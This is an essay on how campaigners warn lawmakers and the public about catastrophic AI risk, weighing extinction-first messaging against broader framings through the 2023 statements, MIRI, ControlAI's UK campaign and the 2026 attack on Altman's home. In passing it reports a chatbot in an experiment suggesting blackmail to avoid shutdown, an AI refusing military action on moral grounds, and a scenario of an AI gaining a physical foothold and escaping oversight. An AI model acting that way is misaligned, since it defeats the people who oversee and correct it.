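# Warning of AI extinction alone or of many AI risks at once

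## The dispute and the one-sentence statement of 2023

Campaigners, researchers and some politicians want governments to act on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI), meaning the risk of mass death or of humanity permanently losing control to AI, with extinction as the extreme case. They disagree about what to tell the public and lawmakers. Some would talk almost only about extinction. Others would open with jobs or children, name every serious danger they believe in, or make a single demand that supporters can back for their own reasons. People on different sides often agree about the dangers themselves but disagree about how to communicate them and what the political effects would be.

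Legislators have so little time that a campaigner has to choose between warning of extinction alone and warning of many risks. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) described her meetings with UK parliamentarians on behalf of ControlAI, a campaign group. She found that a member of the House of Commons typically has three to five staff, many of them busy with constituency work, and that hardly anyone on these teams can give significant time to AI. Her briefings ran to 45 minutes, but a campaigner who catches a legislator in a corridor may get only one minute, which is enough time to explain one danger or mention five.

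On 2 February 2026, three witnesses each had five minutes to address the Canadian House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics (*Evidence*, 2026). David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, began with human extinction. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with powerful technologies, began with AI replacing a large part of the workforce, but said this was not the biggest risk. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, said that a café has to satisfy a health inspector, while a company can sell an "AI girlfriend for 12-year-olds" without any test. All three warned of losing control of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people in every area.

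Legislators also have their own worries about AI. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), posted by the office of Rep. Min, describes a US congressional roundtable in April 2026. One member feared that federal workers were putting sensitive data into chatbots. Another asked whether to outlaw AI pornography that uses a real person's likeness, and a third worried that an AI model might block lethal military action on moral grounds. A campaigner can build on worries like these or try to replace them with her own.

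### The risks that compete for the minute

Misalignment means an AI system pursuing goals its makers did not intend. Krueger told the Canadian committee that developers can instil goals in a system only approximately, and that a small error might lead a superintelligent system to divert the resources people need to survive. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) summarised how the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio thinks such goals could arise. For instance, developers might specify a goal badly, or a system might adopt a subgoal that helps it reach its target but causes too much harm.

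Power concentration happens when a small group uses AI to gain control of a state or economy and others can no longer check its power. The danger may come from the AI doing exactly what its owners want.

Economic disruption covers mass job loss and the upheaval that would follow. It overlaps with what campaigners call near-term harms, which people already see or expect soon: job loss, harm to children, deepfakes and the local effects of data centres.

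AI welfare refers to the interests AI systems would have if they could suffer or benefit, and to what people would owe them.

Discussing one of these subjects leaves less time for the others and can also make them harder to explain. Krueger told O'Brien of the Associated Press in 2023 that some scientists had hesitated to speak about extinction because they did not want to seem to suggest that AI was conscious or magical. García Martínez met listeners who assumed that a system had to be conscious or evil to scheme against its developers. A campaigner who adds AI welfare to a warning about misalignment may therefore encourage this confusion and spend the rest of her minute clearing it up. Yet leaving a subject out can trouble people who think it matters. The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects misaligned AI to kill everyone, interrupted his March 2023 article in TIME for three paragraphs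 on the possibility that companies would create conscious minds with rights. He wrote that the danger of extinction did not depend on this possibility, but that he felt morally bound to mention it.

### What a campaign can keep narrow

Message discipline means repeating one message and not adding others, so that the audience remembers it. García Martínez gave a practical reason for it. Legislators who back a campaign later have to explain it to constituents and colleagues in their own words, and they can forget a dense argument by the next day even if it persuaded them in the meeting. Her rule of thumb was to keep 80% of a pitch constant and experiment with the rest.

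Framing means presenting an issue through one aspect of it rather than another. Tegmark used his café example to frame superintelligence as a product safety issue, while a military officer might frame the same system as a national security issue. A disciplined campaign can use either frame, as long as it keeps to the one it chose.

People who call for "focus" tend to confuse three kinds of narrowness. A campaign can discuss only one risk. It can make only one demand, such as a ban on a certain kind of system, however many risks its speakers mention. Or it can turn away allies whose politics or motives it dislikes. A campaign can be narrow in one of these ways but not in another. For example, a coalition of unions, churches and AI researchers might demand a single ban, while its speakers would probably name half a dozen risks. A group of scientists might speak only of extinction but make no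 demand because they cannot agree on a remedy.

However narrow its focus, a campaign aimed at legislators needs salience as well as agreement. Salience is how important people think an issue is compared with other issues, as distinct from their opinion on it. In a YouGov poll for ControlAI, 87% of UK respondents supported requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release, but a legislator can agree with them and still do nothing. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, a sequel in which García Martínez continues her account to February 2026, compares superintelligence with a bus service that fails to get constituents to work. The bus problem is specific and close to home, while superintelligence can feel overwhelming and distant. By her account, superintelligence became more salient to members of Parliament once constituents began emailing them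 about it, and members engaged more readily when they saw colleagues they trusted doing so.

### The pause letter of March 2023

Two public warnings in the spring of 2023 made opposite choices about what to keep narrow. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, came first. It asked whether people should let machines flood their information channels with propaganda, and whether they should automate away all the jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might replace them, and risk losing control of civilisation. Its main demand was specific. All AI laboratories should stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's new model at the time, for at least six months, and governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not act quickly. The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of computing power, watermarks, audits,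 liability and public money for safety research.

Nine days later, the institute had to explain in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it was not asking for a halt to all AI research or to systems already on the market.

The letter had 27,565 signatures by 5 May. Bengio signed, as did Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and the entrepreneurs Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak. Few people at the leading AI companies did. Meyer (2023) recalled in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Yudkowsky also objected to the demand and refused to sign, because he thought it far too weak. He wrote in TIME that six months would be better than nothing, but that the letter understated the danger. He wanted an indefinite,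 worldwide halt to large training runs, backed by a willingness to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

### Twenty-two words

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, followed with its *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023. The statement is a single sentence of 22 words. It calls on the world to make reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a priority, alongside other dangers to whole societies, and gives pandemics and nuclear war as examples.

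In a short preamble, the organisers explained why the statement was so short. People were discussing a broad spectrum of AI risks, but many still found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe ones. The organisers wanted to remove that obstacle and make it common knowledge how many experts took those risks seriously.

Krueger told the Canadian committee that he had initiated the statement. He said that for most of his time in the field, researchers had treated extinction as a taboo subject and feared that raising it would hurt their careers. In 2023 he had told O'Brien that he was not committed to any particular kind of risk, but that extinction by AI systems out of human control had historically been the most controversial. On this account, the organisers singled out extinction because it was the hardest danger to mention, not because they thought the others unimportant.

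Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, gave his fullest explanation of the one-sentence format to Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*. He said one sentence could unite experts who shared a general concern but disagreed about specific risks or how to prevent them. A long list of proposed interventions, he said, "dilutes the message". He gave a similar explanation to Meyer's magazine, Fortune, and added that readers of a longer text might object to small details.

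The organisers first showed the sentence to a few prominent experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak freely, and then it went to the major laboratories. Only AI scientists and notable figures could sign, as TheWrap's *AI Leaders Warn* noted, and the Center for AI Safety checked each signature by email or personal contact. More than 350 people working in AI had signed by the day of release. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), they included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, executives from Microsoft, professors from Chinese universities, and scholars of pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. No leader from Meta signed, nor did its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun.

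The pause letter had far more signatories, but those who signed the shorter statement held widely differing views. Altman and Yudkowsky both signed it. In *What is the real point of all these letters warning about AI?*, Yudkowsky told Sullivan that the sentence sounds true both to someone who thinks the problem is more or less under control and to someone who expects AI to kill everyone by default. "That's a tent large enough to include me," he wrote. Bengio and Russell signed both documents, while Musk and Wozniak signed only the pause letter. A supporter of the pause letter, commenting on the forum announcement *Statement on AI Extinction*, thought that such a simple text made it easier to assemble a broad coalition and helped keep the discussion on topic.

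The center named one risk, made no demand and sought a wide alliance, while the Future of Life Institute had named several risks and made a demand that few company leaders would accept. The center later drew a similar distinction in its *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, describing its own statement as an attempt to establish a consensus about the risk and the institute's pause letter as a call for a specific policy on a clear timetable.

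### The company the sentence keeps

Even this sentence does not mention AI alone. It sets extinction from AI beside two dangers that governments already have ministries and treaties for, a comparison that conveys how large the drafters think the danger is without giving a probability. They asked for AI to be added to an existing list of priorities but did not say how high it should rank. Krueger now goes further. His essay for a study of resilience, *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026), has the stronger claim in its title, and he told the Canadian committee that the issue should be every nation's first priority in foreign policy. Fewer than 350 people would probably have signed a statement that strong.

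The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war was also criticized. In *There's Little Evidence for Today's AI Alarmism* (2023), David Moschella of ITIF, a technology-policy think tank, argued that AI, unlike a virus, is a valuable tool that people want to use and, unlike a bomb, is not primarily a military technology. He thought climate change would have been a better parallel, since fossil fuels also bring great benefits and do their damage gradually. He suspected that the drafters had chosen sudden disasters to create urgency. Much of this criticism does not apply to the statement, which is about priority and does not claim that AI resembles a virus. But Moschella had a point, because pandemics and nuclear war suggest speed and emergency powers, and the drafters offered no argument for either. The environmental writer Bill McKibben signed even though the statement left out climate change,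 because he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped it might do better this time.

### What the sentence left out

The statement contains no explanation of how AI could cause extinction or how to prevent it. DW noted on the day that the organisers had not specified the risks, their severity, how to reduce them or who should be responsible. A professor of AI, writing in Freethink's *If we’re going to label AI an “extinction risk”*, had met many of the signatories and respected them, but complained that they had offered no tangible scenario and had left the public with a general alarm and nothing to do about it. The center's website did list eight categories of risk at the time, including weapons, manipulation of the news and support for oppressive regimes. The professor could see how weapons might lead to extinction, but thought those making the claim should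 explain how the other seven could.

Yudkowsky had already described a scenario in TIME two months earlier, in which an AI emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins on request and so gains a foothold in the physical world. In June, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) surveyed the main sources of danger at length. Adding any one of these accounts to the sentence would probably have reduced the number of signatures, because experts who fear the same outcome disagree about how it would happen. The omission was therefore deliberate. The professor's complaint still holds for a legislator who reads only the 22 words.

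The statement's lack of a remedy aroused more suspicion. Hendrycks told Fortune that he hoped the statement would inspire thought about policy. Meyer thought its emptiness attracted the company heads, who could advertise the power of their technology without limiting their own options. He also objected, as many critics did, that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms already under way. Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, told Fast Company Middle East that she would believe the signatories when they quit their jobs and unplugged the data centres. Self-interest may well explain some signatures, but not Yudkowsky's, since he wanted those data centres shut. Because the statement made no demand, people who hoped for no regulation could sign it alongside people who thought no proposal yet went far enough, and readers cannot tell from the list of names who held which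 view.

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, criticized the choice of risk. They argued that the phrase "extinction from AI" suggests a rogue machine, when a reckless or malicious person using AI could do the same damage much sooner. They also argued that the industry leaders who signed were the people best placed to use AI to gather power and wealth. Finally, they said that most signatories surely thought runaway AI was some way off, so more urgent harms should come first. Unlike the argument about power, this last argument depends on how far off runaway AI is, and it has weakened with time. In 2026, Krueger told the Canadian committee that superintelligence was about five years away if nobody intervened.

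Campaigners have since used the sentence as a credential. If García Martínez tells a parliamentarian that AI poses an extinction risk, the likely answer is "How so?", and she has to make the case on her own authority. So she quotes the statement and hands over the list of signatories, where readers are surprised to find Bill Gates. ControlAI based its UK campaign text on a paraphrase of the sentence and added a demand for binding regulation of the most powerful systems, which the original lacks. Parliamentary staff had warned that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", but more than 100 parliamentarians had signed by February 2026. García Martínez was reporting on her own campaign, and ControlAI did not test a milder text for comparison. Her figures therefore show that parliamentarians will support a text containing the word, but not whether another opening would have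 won more support.

### Four positions

Supporters of extinction-first messaging want all communication to open with and focus on the danger that AI could kill everyone. Others, including Emslie (2025), would start with near-term harms, especially to jobs and children, because people already worry about them. A third group would name every serious risk, including power concentration and AI welfare, even if this makes the message longer and less memorable. A fourth would unite people behind one demand, whatever their reasons for supporting it, as the Future of Life Institute tried to do in October 2025 with a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence.

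## The case for putting extinction first

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works and Nate Soares is president, used to focus on technical research into making advanced AI safe, but in 2024 it turned to policy and communication. In the strategy it published that year, MIRI said its objective was to convince the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI, the most capable general systems, worldwide. Its staff believe that "nothing but the full unvarnished message" can achieve this, and they accept that some people in politics may stop inviting them because of it.

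Proponents of putting extinction first are asking governments for a great deal, which explains much of their argument. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026) summarises the treaty that MIRI has drafted, under which countries would gather the expensive chips that large AI models need into a limited number of data centres and run them only under international supervision. Worrying about deepfakes gives a legislator no reason to agree to that.

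### Worries the speaker does not share

Soares and Yudkowsky published a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in 2025, with an online supplement. In the supplement's *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares replied to people who fear superintelligence but would rather talk about job loss, chatbots that help bioterrorists or the water that data centres use.

His first reason is honesty. A campaigner who fears extinction but talks about deepfakes has to argue for something she thinks is secondary. Soares expects her arguments to sound slightly off, for the same reasons she ranks the issue lower, and listeners to conclude that she is confused or hiding something. Either way, they will not want her as an ally or a source of information. MIRI's staff try to follow this principle. According to *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)*, written by a member of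 the communications team, they do not conceal their aims, knowingly use weak arguments, or ask for more than they want in order to settle for less.

Soares's claim that listeners can tell is an empirical one, but it is based on experience rather than measurements. The argument from honesty also favours extinction-first messaging only for people whose main concern is extinction. It counts against a campaigner who feigns an interest in children's safety, but not against one who is truly worried about both children and extinction, and it gives a union leader a good reason to talk about jobs.

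### How officials and readers responded

Many campaigners avoid talking about extinction because they expect ridicule. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares argued that they partly cause the ridicule themselves, because people notice a speaker's embarrassment. He described a dinner with an elected official at which he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that his worries were much bigger. He feared AI would improve itself into a superintelligence and wipe everyone out, and thought this could start in as little as three years.

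The story shows that the guests had underestimated the official, but it isn't evidence that blunt talk persuades anyone, since he held this view before they spoke. Officials who agree to have dinner with people worried about AI are also likely to be more worried than their colleagues. Soares cannot share most details of such meetings, and some of his friends suspect that officials tell supporters what they want to hear.

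Soares's evidence from the book is better, because he reported some of the refusals. He and Yudkowsky asked about seven national security professionals for an endorsement. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. People they reached through distant acquaintances also responded well, though friends of friends may be inclined to be kind. Cold emails to celebrities such as Barack Obama mostly failed. Most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment, and by mid-2025 no member of Congress who had praised the book in private would do so in public. Soares tried to keep a table of the attempts, but it "quickly devolved into chaos", so nobody can calculate an overall success rate.

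Reviewers who had not agreed to write a blurb for the book were more critical. Chilson (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, wrote that an extraordinary claim requires extraordinary evidence, which he did not find. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) also found too little evidence in the book, and a reviewer in Lawfare judged its thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions. To many people the scenario sounds like science fiction. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, most AI experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the species. Soares would answer a dismissive listener by pointing to the Nobel laureates, laboratory heads and highly cited researchers who are worried, and asking what the listener knows that they do not. This is a good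 reply to anyone who thinks the concern is eccentric, but it cannot show that the concern is correct, and an opponent can cite other experts who disagree.

Others suspect that the warnings are industry hype. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, political groups with funding from Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump accuse "doomers" of promoting regulation that would favour Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, replied that safety advocates are not raising the alarm in order to help the laboratories, but he conceded that many of them risk being too cosy with the companies. The charge is weak against MIRI, because its proposal for international control of every large stock of AI chips would be unlikely to help AI companies sell their products.

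### Remedies that leave superintelligence alone

A law against deepfakes leaves a company free to train a superintelligence. Soares argued that even measures against AI-assisted bioterrorism differ greatly from those that would stop the race to superintelligence, and that years of talking about such problems had produced nothing to prevent it. People who doubt that superintelligence would be deadly can still agree that these measures would not stop anyone from building it. But only someone who thinks it would kill everyone by default, whoever built it, has to conclude that nothing less than a worldwide halt is enough.

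Soares conceded that "there isn't zero overlap" between the issues, and wrote that pointing out where they overlap could build support for action on superintelligence. Yudkowsky gave the example of some politicians who asked him about their proposal to ban new data centres in their country until it had sensible regulations. He replied that an AI could take your job, and a superintelligence could kill you, just as easily from a data centre abroad. The politicians later added a ban on exporting data-centre chips to countries without similar rules, which people worried about jobs and people worried about extinction both had reason to want. Yudkowsky thought it plausible that his remark had helped.

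### Too little time for a gentle introduction

Soares doubts that campaigners have time to start with familiar harms and lead people up to superintelligence over several years. When he wrote, the heads of AI companies were saying that AI that does research better than humans could arrive within one to four years. He and Yudkowsky hoped this was wrong but did not know that it was. This part of the case depends on forecasts of AI progress and would hold even if superintelligence turned out to be harmless.

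Urgent warnings can lose credibility if years pass without disaster. Suppose a politician signs an extinction warning in 2026, and by 2033 AI has cured diseases and put people out of work but caused no mass deaths. He may look foolish just when the danger is becoming acute, and his colleagues will be slower to listen the next time. Public interest has already dipped once. The introduction to an interview with Soares in *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, 2026) describes how people talked about existential risk in 2023 and then moved on to using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties.

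The best reply is that progress in AI keeps people's attention on the subject. If progress had stalled after 2023, the warnings would look silly by now, but the technology improves every few months, which gives people new reasons to wonder where it is heading. Campaigners can also avoid giving a date. The book's title is conditional, so a year in which nobody builds superintelligence does not refute it. ControlAI takes a bigger risk by saying in *Superintelligent AI* that superintelligence could arrive before 2030, because many readers will have forgotten the "could" by 2031.

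### Why MIRI distrusts compromise

Politicians form coalitions by trading concessions. MIRI fears that this process would weaken any law meant to keep humanity alive until it was useless. Its staff think legislators will pass and enforce a strong enough law only if they understand that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, "including their children". In the meantime, MIRI makes a smaller request for what it calls an off-switch, in which governments and laboratories would set up the controls on computing hardware that they would need to halt development later.

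Soares and a friend drew opposite lessons from SB 1047, a California bill that, in his summary, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised the bill's drafters to be far more explicit about extinction and to give it teeth. The legislature weakened the bill before passing it, and the governor vetoed it. The friend, who had helped write it, thought a slightly milder bill might have survived. Soares concluded that the politicians who complained that regulation would let China take the lead or protect the biggest companies had never understood the bill to be about extinction. He added that people who believed everyone was about to die would be unlikely to ask for annual reports.

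He admitted that the episode fitted both views. His friend was later surprised by the book's endorsements, but noted that although courage worked in 2025, it might not have worked in 2023. AI had also improved a lot in between, which may have changed more minds than candour did.

This step depends more than any other on the belief that superintelligence would kill everyone by default. A compromise is worth nothing if only a halt can save people, but if annual reports or outside testing would make disaster somewhat less likely, a weak law requiring them is worth having.

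### The case at 10%

Many people who fear superintelligence are much less certain than Yudkowsky. More than 70 British MPs and peers called for a ban on superintelligent AI in September 2026 after experts, including an Anthropic employee, warned of a more than 10% chance that it could wipe out humanity, according to BriefTea's *UK lawmakers urge Andy Burnham to ban superintelligent AI*. With about eight billion people alive, a 10% risk amounts to 800 million expected deaths, which is more than enough to justify an alarm.

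Someone who holds this view still has to be honest, which means saying "one in ten". In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, approved of saying that one thing will follow from another if the speaker thinks it very likely, and gave above 90% as an example. By that standard, she cannot use the title of Soares and Yudkowsky's book as her slogan. If she also believes that AI poses other dangers of similar size, she cannot honestly treat extinction as the only one.

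Giving the lower number may even help her. A commenter on *Communications in Hard Mode* argued that overstated certainty lets opponents mock "doomers" as foolish or dishonest, and that even a 50% chance of everyone dying would alarm people enough. A MIRI employee replied that the institute gives its own opinion and does not claim to speak for experts as a whole. A listener also does not need to be convinced that extinction is coming to take the proposals seriously. In his qualified endorsement of the book, Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's joint AI center, doubted that AI was on course to cause extinction but thought the proposals deserved serious consideration.

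Her estimate of the extinction risk affects what she should accept in a negotiation, but not how officials react to plain speech or how soon superintelligence might arrive. If a licensing law cut the risk from 10% to 8%, it would prevent 160 million expected deaths, and she would be wrong to reject it for not being a halt. She therefore has a strong reason to mention extinction early and plainly, but a much weaker reason to mention only extinction.

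### ControlAI in Parliament

ControlAI has kept better records than Soares. It began in December 2024 with no contacts in the UK Parliament and about three staff to brief politicians. The staff wrote to members cold, briefed those who agreed to meet, and asked them to sign a statement. Signatories could then speak in public and take action in Parliament. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, wrote that the group informs lawmakers "without mincing words" (Andrea (2026), in *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report*).

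lgonza and a co-author reported in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* that 125 parliamentarians had signed in support of ControlAI's campaign by 5 May 2026. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings, and about 48.5% of the politicians it met who did not already support the campaign signed afterwards. In August, the group's website listed "over 125" parliamentarians, along with more than 30 lawmakers in Canada.

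Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, won the support of 246 parliamentarians in about five and a half years, or roughly 45 a year. ControlAI won more than 90 a year, even though Zero Hour started with an issue that Parliament had already accepted.

These figures have a selection problem too. A member who agrees to a briefing on extinction is probably more open to the subject than one who ignores the email, so the 48.5% does not apply to Parliament as a whole. About 46 of the 650 members of the Commons had signed. The co-authors disclosed a conflict of interest, because they belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, and they chose the comparison campaigns themselves. ControlAI has mostly reached people without executive power. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, lgonza counted at least 530 meetings between ministers and the AI industry or its supporters, and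 about one with ControlAI.

The wording of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* matters as much as the count. Its first sentence attributes the 2023 warning about extinction to Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads, but omits the warning's comparison to pandemics and nuclear war. The second praises specialised AI for its benefits to growth, innovation and public services. The third reads: "Superintelligent AI systems would compromise national and global security." The fourth and last says that the UK can have the benefits and reduce the risks if it brings in the binding rules it has promised for the most powerful systems.

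A signatory therefore repeats other people's statements about extinction, while her own claims are about security. She asks the government only to keep a promise. Such a statement is easier to sign than MIRI's message, and signing it does not prove that she expects AI to kill anyone.

The campaign has emphasised security more as it has moved towards legislation. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, worked with ControlAI on an amendment that would let a minister shut down data centres in an emergency. The amendment defines superintelligence as systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability", according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. In September Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence. The MPs and peers who wrote to the prime minister in support, including 15 former ministers,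 called superintelligence a "national and international security threat" (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government declined to back the bill, and such private members' bills very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*.

The campaign is good evidence that politicians will listen to a briefing about extinction and sign a text that mentions it. It is weaker evidence for MIRI's refusal to compromise, because in the UK ControlAI first asked for regulation that the government had already promised and only later for a ban. ControlAI therefore brought legislators along gradually, though it did so by increasing its demands rather than by starting with lesser risks.

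### Paying for an audience

ControlAI has also warned the public about extinction through paid videos. The videos on its own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026, while a single paid collaboration drew 1.6 million and an episode it sponsored of SciShow, a popular science programme, drew 1.8 million. One of the collaborations was titled "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You".

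View counts measure curiosity. Hank Green, who made the SciShow episode, leans towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us", and extinction scores lowest in some message tests. Trying to attract viewers can also conflict with the honesty that MIRI values. Drew Spartz, who runs another channel about AI safety, made a video about an experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video did poorly until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in the research paper, and then it reached 10 million views.

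### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, a man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco, then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. Nobody was hurt. Prosecutors charged a 20-year-old with attempted murder, OPB reported in *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). When he appeared in court in July, the judge scheduled a preliminary hearing and more became known about his mental health, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

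The suspect had apparently feared extinction. A blog account in his name discussed Soares and Yudkowsky's book, and in December he wrote on the public Discord server of PauseAI, a protest group: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) reports that a moderator threatened to ban him if he called for violence.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and critic of AI alarmism, said that apocalyptic talk can radicalise "young, anxious followers" even if nobody calls for violence (Goldman, *Pause AI and Stop AI*, 2026). The NonZero Newsletter reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the doomers' ideas "do have consequences", and that the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan singled out the title of the book.

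Campaigners condemned the attack at once. Aguirre called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). PauseAI condemned all violence in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) and said the suspect had posted 34 messages but had held no role in the group and attended no events. It argued that without peaceful movements, frightened people would act alone, with nobody to urge restraint.

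Yudkowsky rejected the claim that anyone who really expected extinction would resort to violence, arguing that violence could not prevent it. Other researchers would replace anyone who was harmed, and other companies would buy the chips of any company that was ruined. He thought that only a law that applied everywhere could work, and that terrorism would lose the law's supporters the sympathy they needed to pass it. He distinguished the lawful force behind a treaty, which people can foresee and avoid, from an individual's attack. Soares similarly wrote that "high stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones."

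These replies show that the belief does not justify violence. But Weiss-Blatt's claim is about how a desperate person might react to the message, and a sound argument may not persuade him. A peaceful outlet does not always help either. The suspect had found PauseAI and had also joined the forum of Stop AI, a more confrontational group, where he asked whether talk of violence would get him banned. He stopped posting after being told that it would. Still, one case awaiting trial cannot show how much the warnings contributed, or whether he would have been drawn to some other cause without them.

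Mowshowitz urged campaigners to stop calling AI developers murderers or evil, and to stop saying that the labs had brought violence on themselves. But he said those who believed that superintelligence would probably kill everyone should keep saying so, because that is a claim about cause and effect.

Warning about jobs instead of extinction would not remove the danger of violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Goldman that it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of groups that warn about AI. He cited the Luddites, English textile workers who objected to machines that were disrupting their lives and turned to violence after nobody listened.

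## The case for starting with harms people already feel

John Sherman worked in television and video production for decades and, by his own account, knew nothing about AI until he came across Yudkowsky's article in TIME. He is now president of the AI Risk Network and runs a nonprofit that explains extinction risk to ordinary people. Extinction is still his main concern, but he told Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) that campaigners "have to take side roads to get to the destination". The article illustrates the idea with an imaginary family in Ohio. The father is uneasy about new AI policies at his office, and a developer is building a data centre behind the local school. Nobody is sure what the teenager does on ChatGPT, and the daughter at college talks of dropping out to work in construction. Sherman wants campaigners to go straight to people with worries like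 these. He is open about his main concern, so Soares's charge that such campaigners sound as if they are hiding something largely doesn't apply to him.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, made a similar case using surveys and psychology. Emslie is one of the four authors, and two of the others work at the Seismic Foundation, which studies public attitudes to AI. All four accept that AI could cause extinction, but they argue that when voters care little about an issue, lobbyists and officials settle it among themselves, so AI policy will suit the industry unless many people demand something else.

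In their view, warnings of extinction have not created that demand. Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the one-sentence statement of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when the press reported that Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, had killed himself after conversations with a chatbot. They admit that search figures are volatile and may not predict lasting political action.

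### Three psychological barriers

Extinction came last of six themes in the authors' own message test, and last in a British trial by the Social Change Lab. Trippenbach and colleagues offered three psychological reasons people might resist the subject.

The first reason to start with harms people already feel is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, people who are reminded of their own mortality become defensive, cling to their existing view of the world and dismiss whatever disturbed them. The authors therefore expect a title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to catch people's attention but then put most of them off. They add that AI safety campaigners may find this hard to believe, because such warnings moved the campaigners themselves to act.

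However, the studies they cite concern other kinds of message, such as advertising and conversations about cancer care. Campaigners against superintelligence warn of deaths that governments could prevent, which may make people more willing to listen than a cancer patient facing a death that nobody can prevent. The theory also fits badly with their best example. A teenager's suicide is a reminder of death too, yet they describe the public's response to Raine's story as extraordinary.

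The second barrier is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate anything that grows by repeated doubling. If a quantity doubles every three months, it will be 256 times as large after two years. Someone who expects it to grow by the same amount every three months will guess nine times as large. Even highly educated people who know about the bias make this mistake. The authors infer that most people cannot grasp how quickly AI might advance once it helps to improve itself, and so find *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, unrealistic.

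This bias might well lead people to think superintelligence is further away than it is. But a campaigner can leave out the growth curve and say, as Sherman does, that companies are building systems they do not know how to control. The bias should also make people complacent about losing their jobs to AI, since that depends on the same progress, but jobs came first in the test.

The third barrier is a lack of personal reference. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, and films such as *The Terminator* make the danger look like a story about killer robots. By contrast, any parent can imagine losing a child. The paper cites the self-reference effect, which it defines as people's tendency to remember information better when they relate it to themselves.

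That effect is on memory, and people can remember a story for years without acting on it, or sign a petition and forget it within days. A message also doesn't have to match a listener's past experience to be about her. A warning that superintelligence could kill her children is as much about her as a warning about the chatbots they use.

### Why nuclear weapons mobilised people

Nuclear war is an obvious counterexample. Nobody has experienced a full-scale one, but *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear attack, influenced public opinion and policy. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply in a footnote that the danger was not abstract in 1983. Schoolchildren had seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and many millions of people had lived through the devastation of the Second World War. People with such memories also led the movement of the 1950s and 1960s that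 brought about the first nuclear treaties.

This reply may explain why viewers could picture a nuclear war, but it makes the first barrier harder to believe, because a film about the destruction of whole cities reminds viewers that they could die, and it mobilised them anyway. If the main obstacle is that people can't picture an AI catastrophe, a campaigner could talk about children or jobs instead, but she could also try to make the catastrophe easier to picture.

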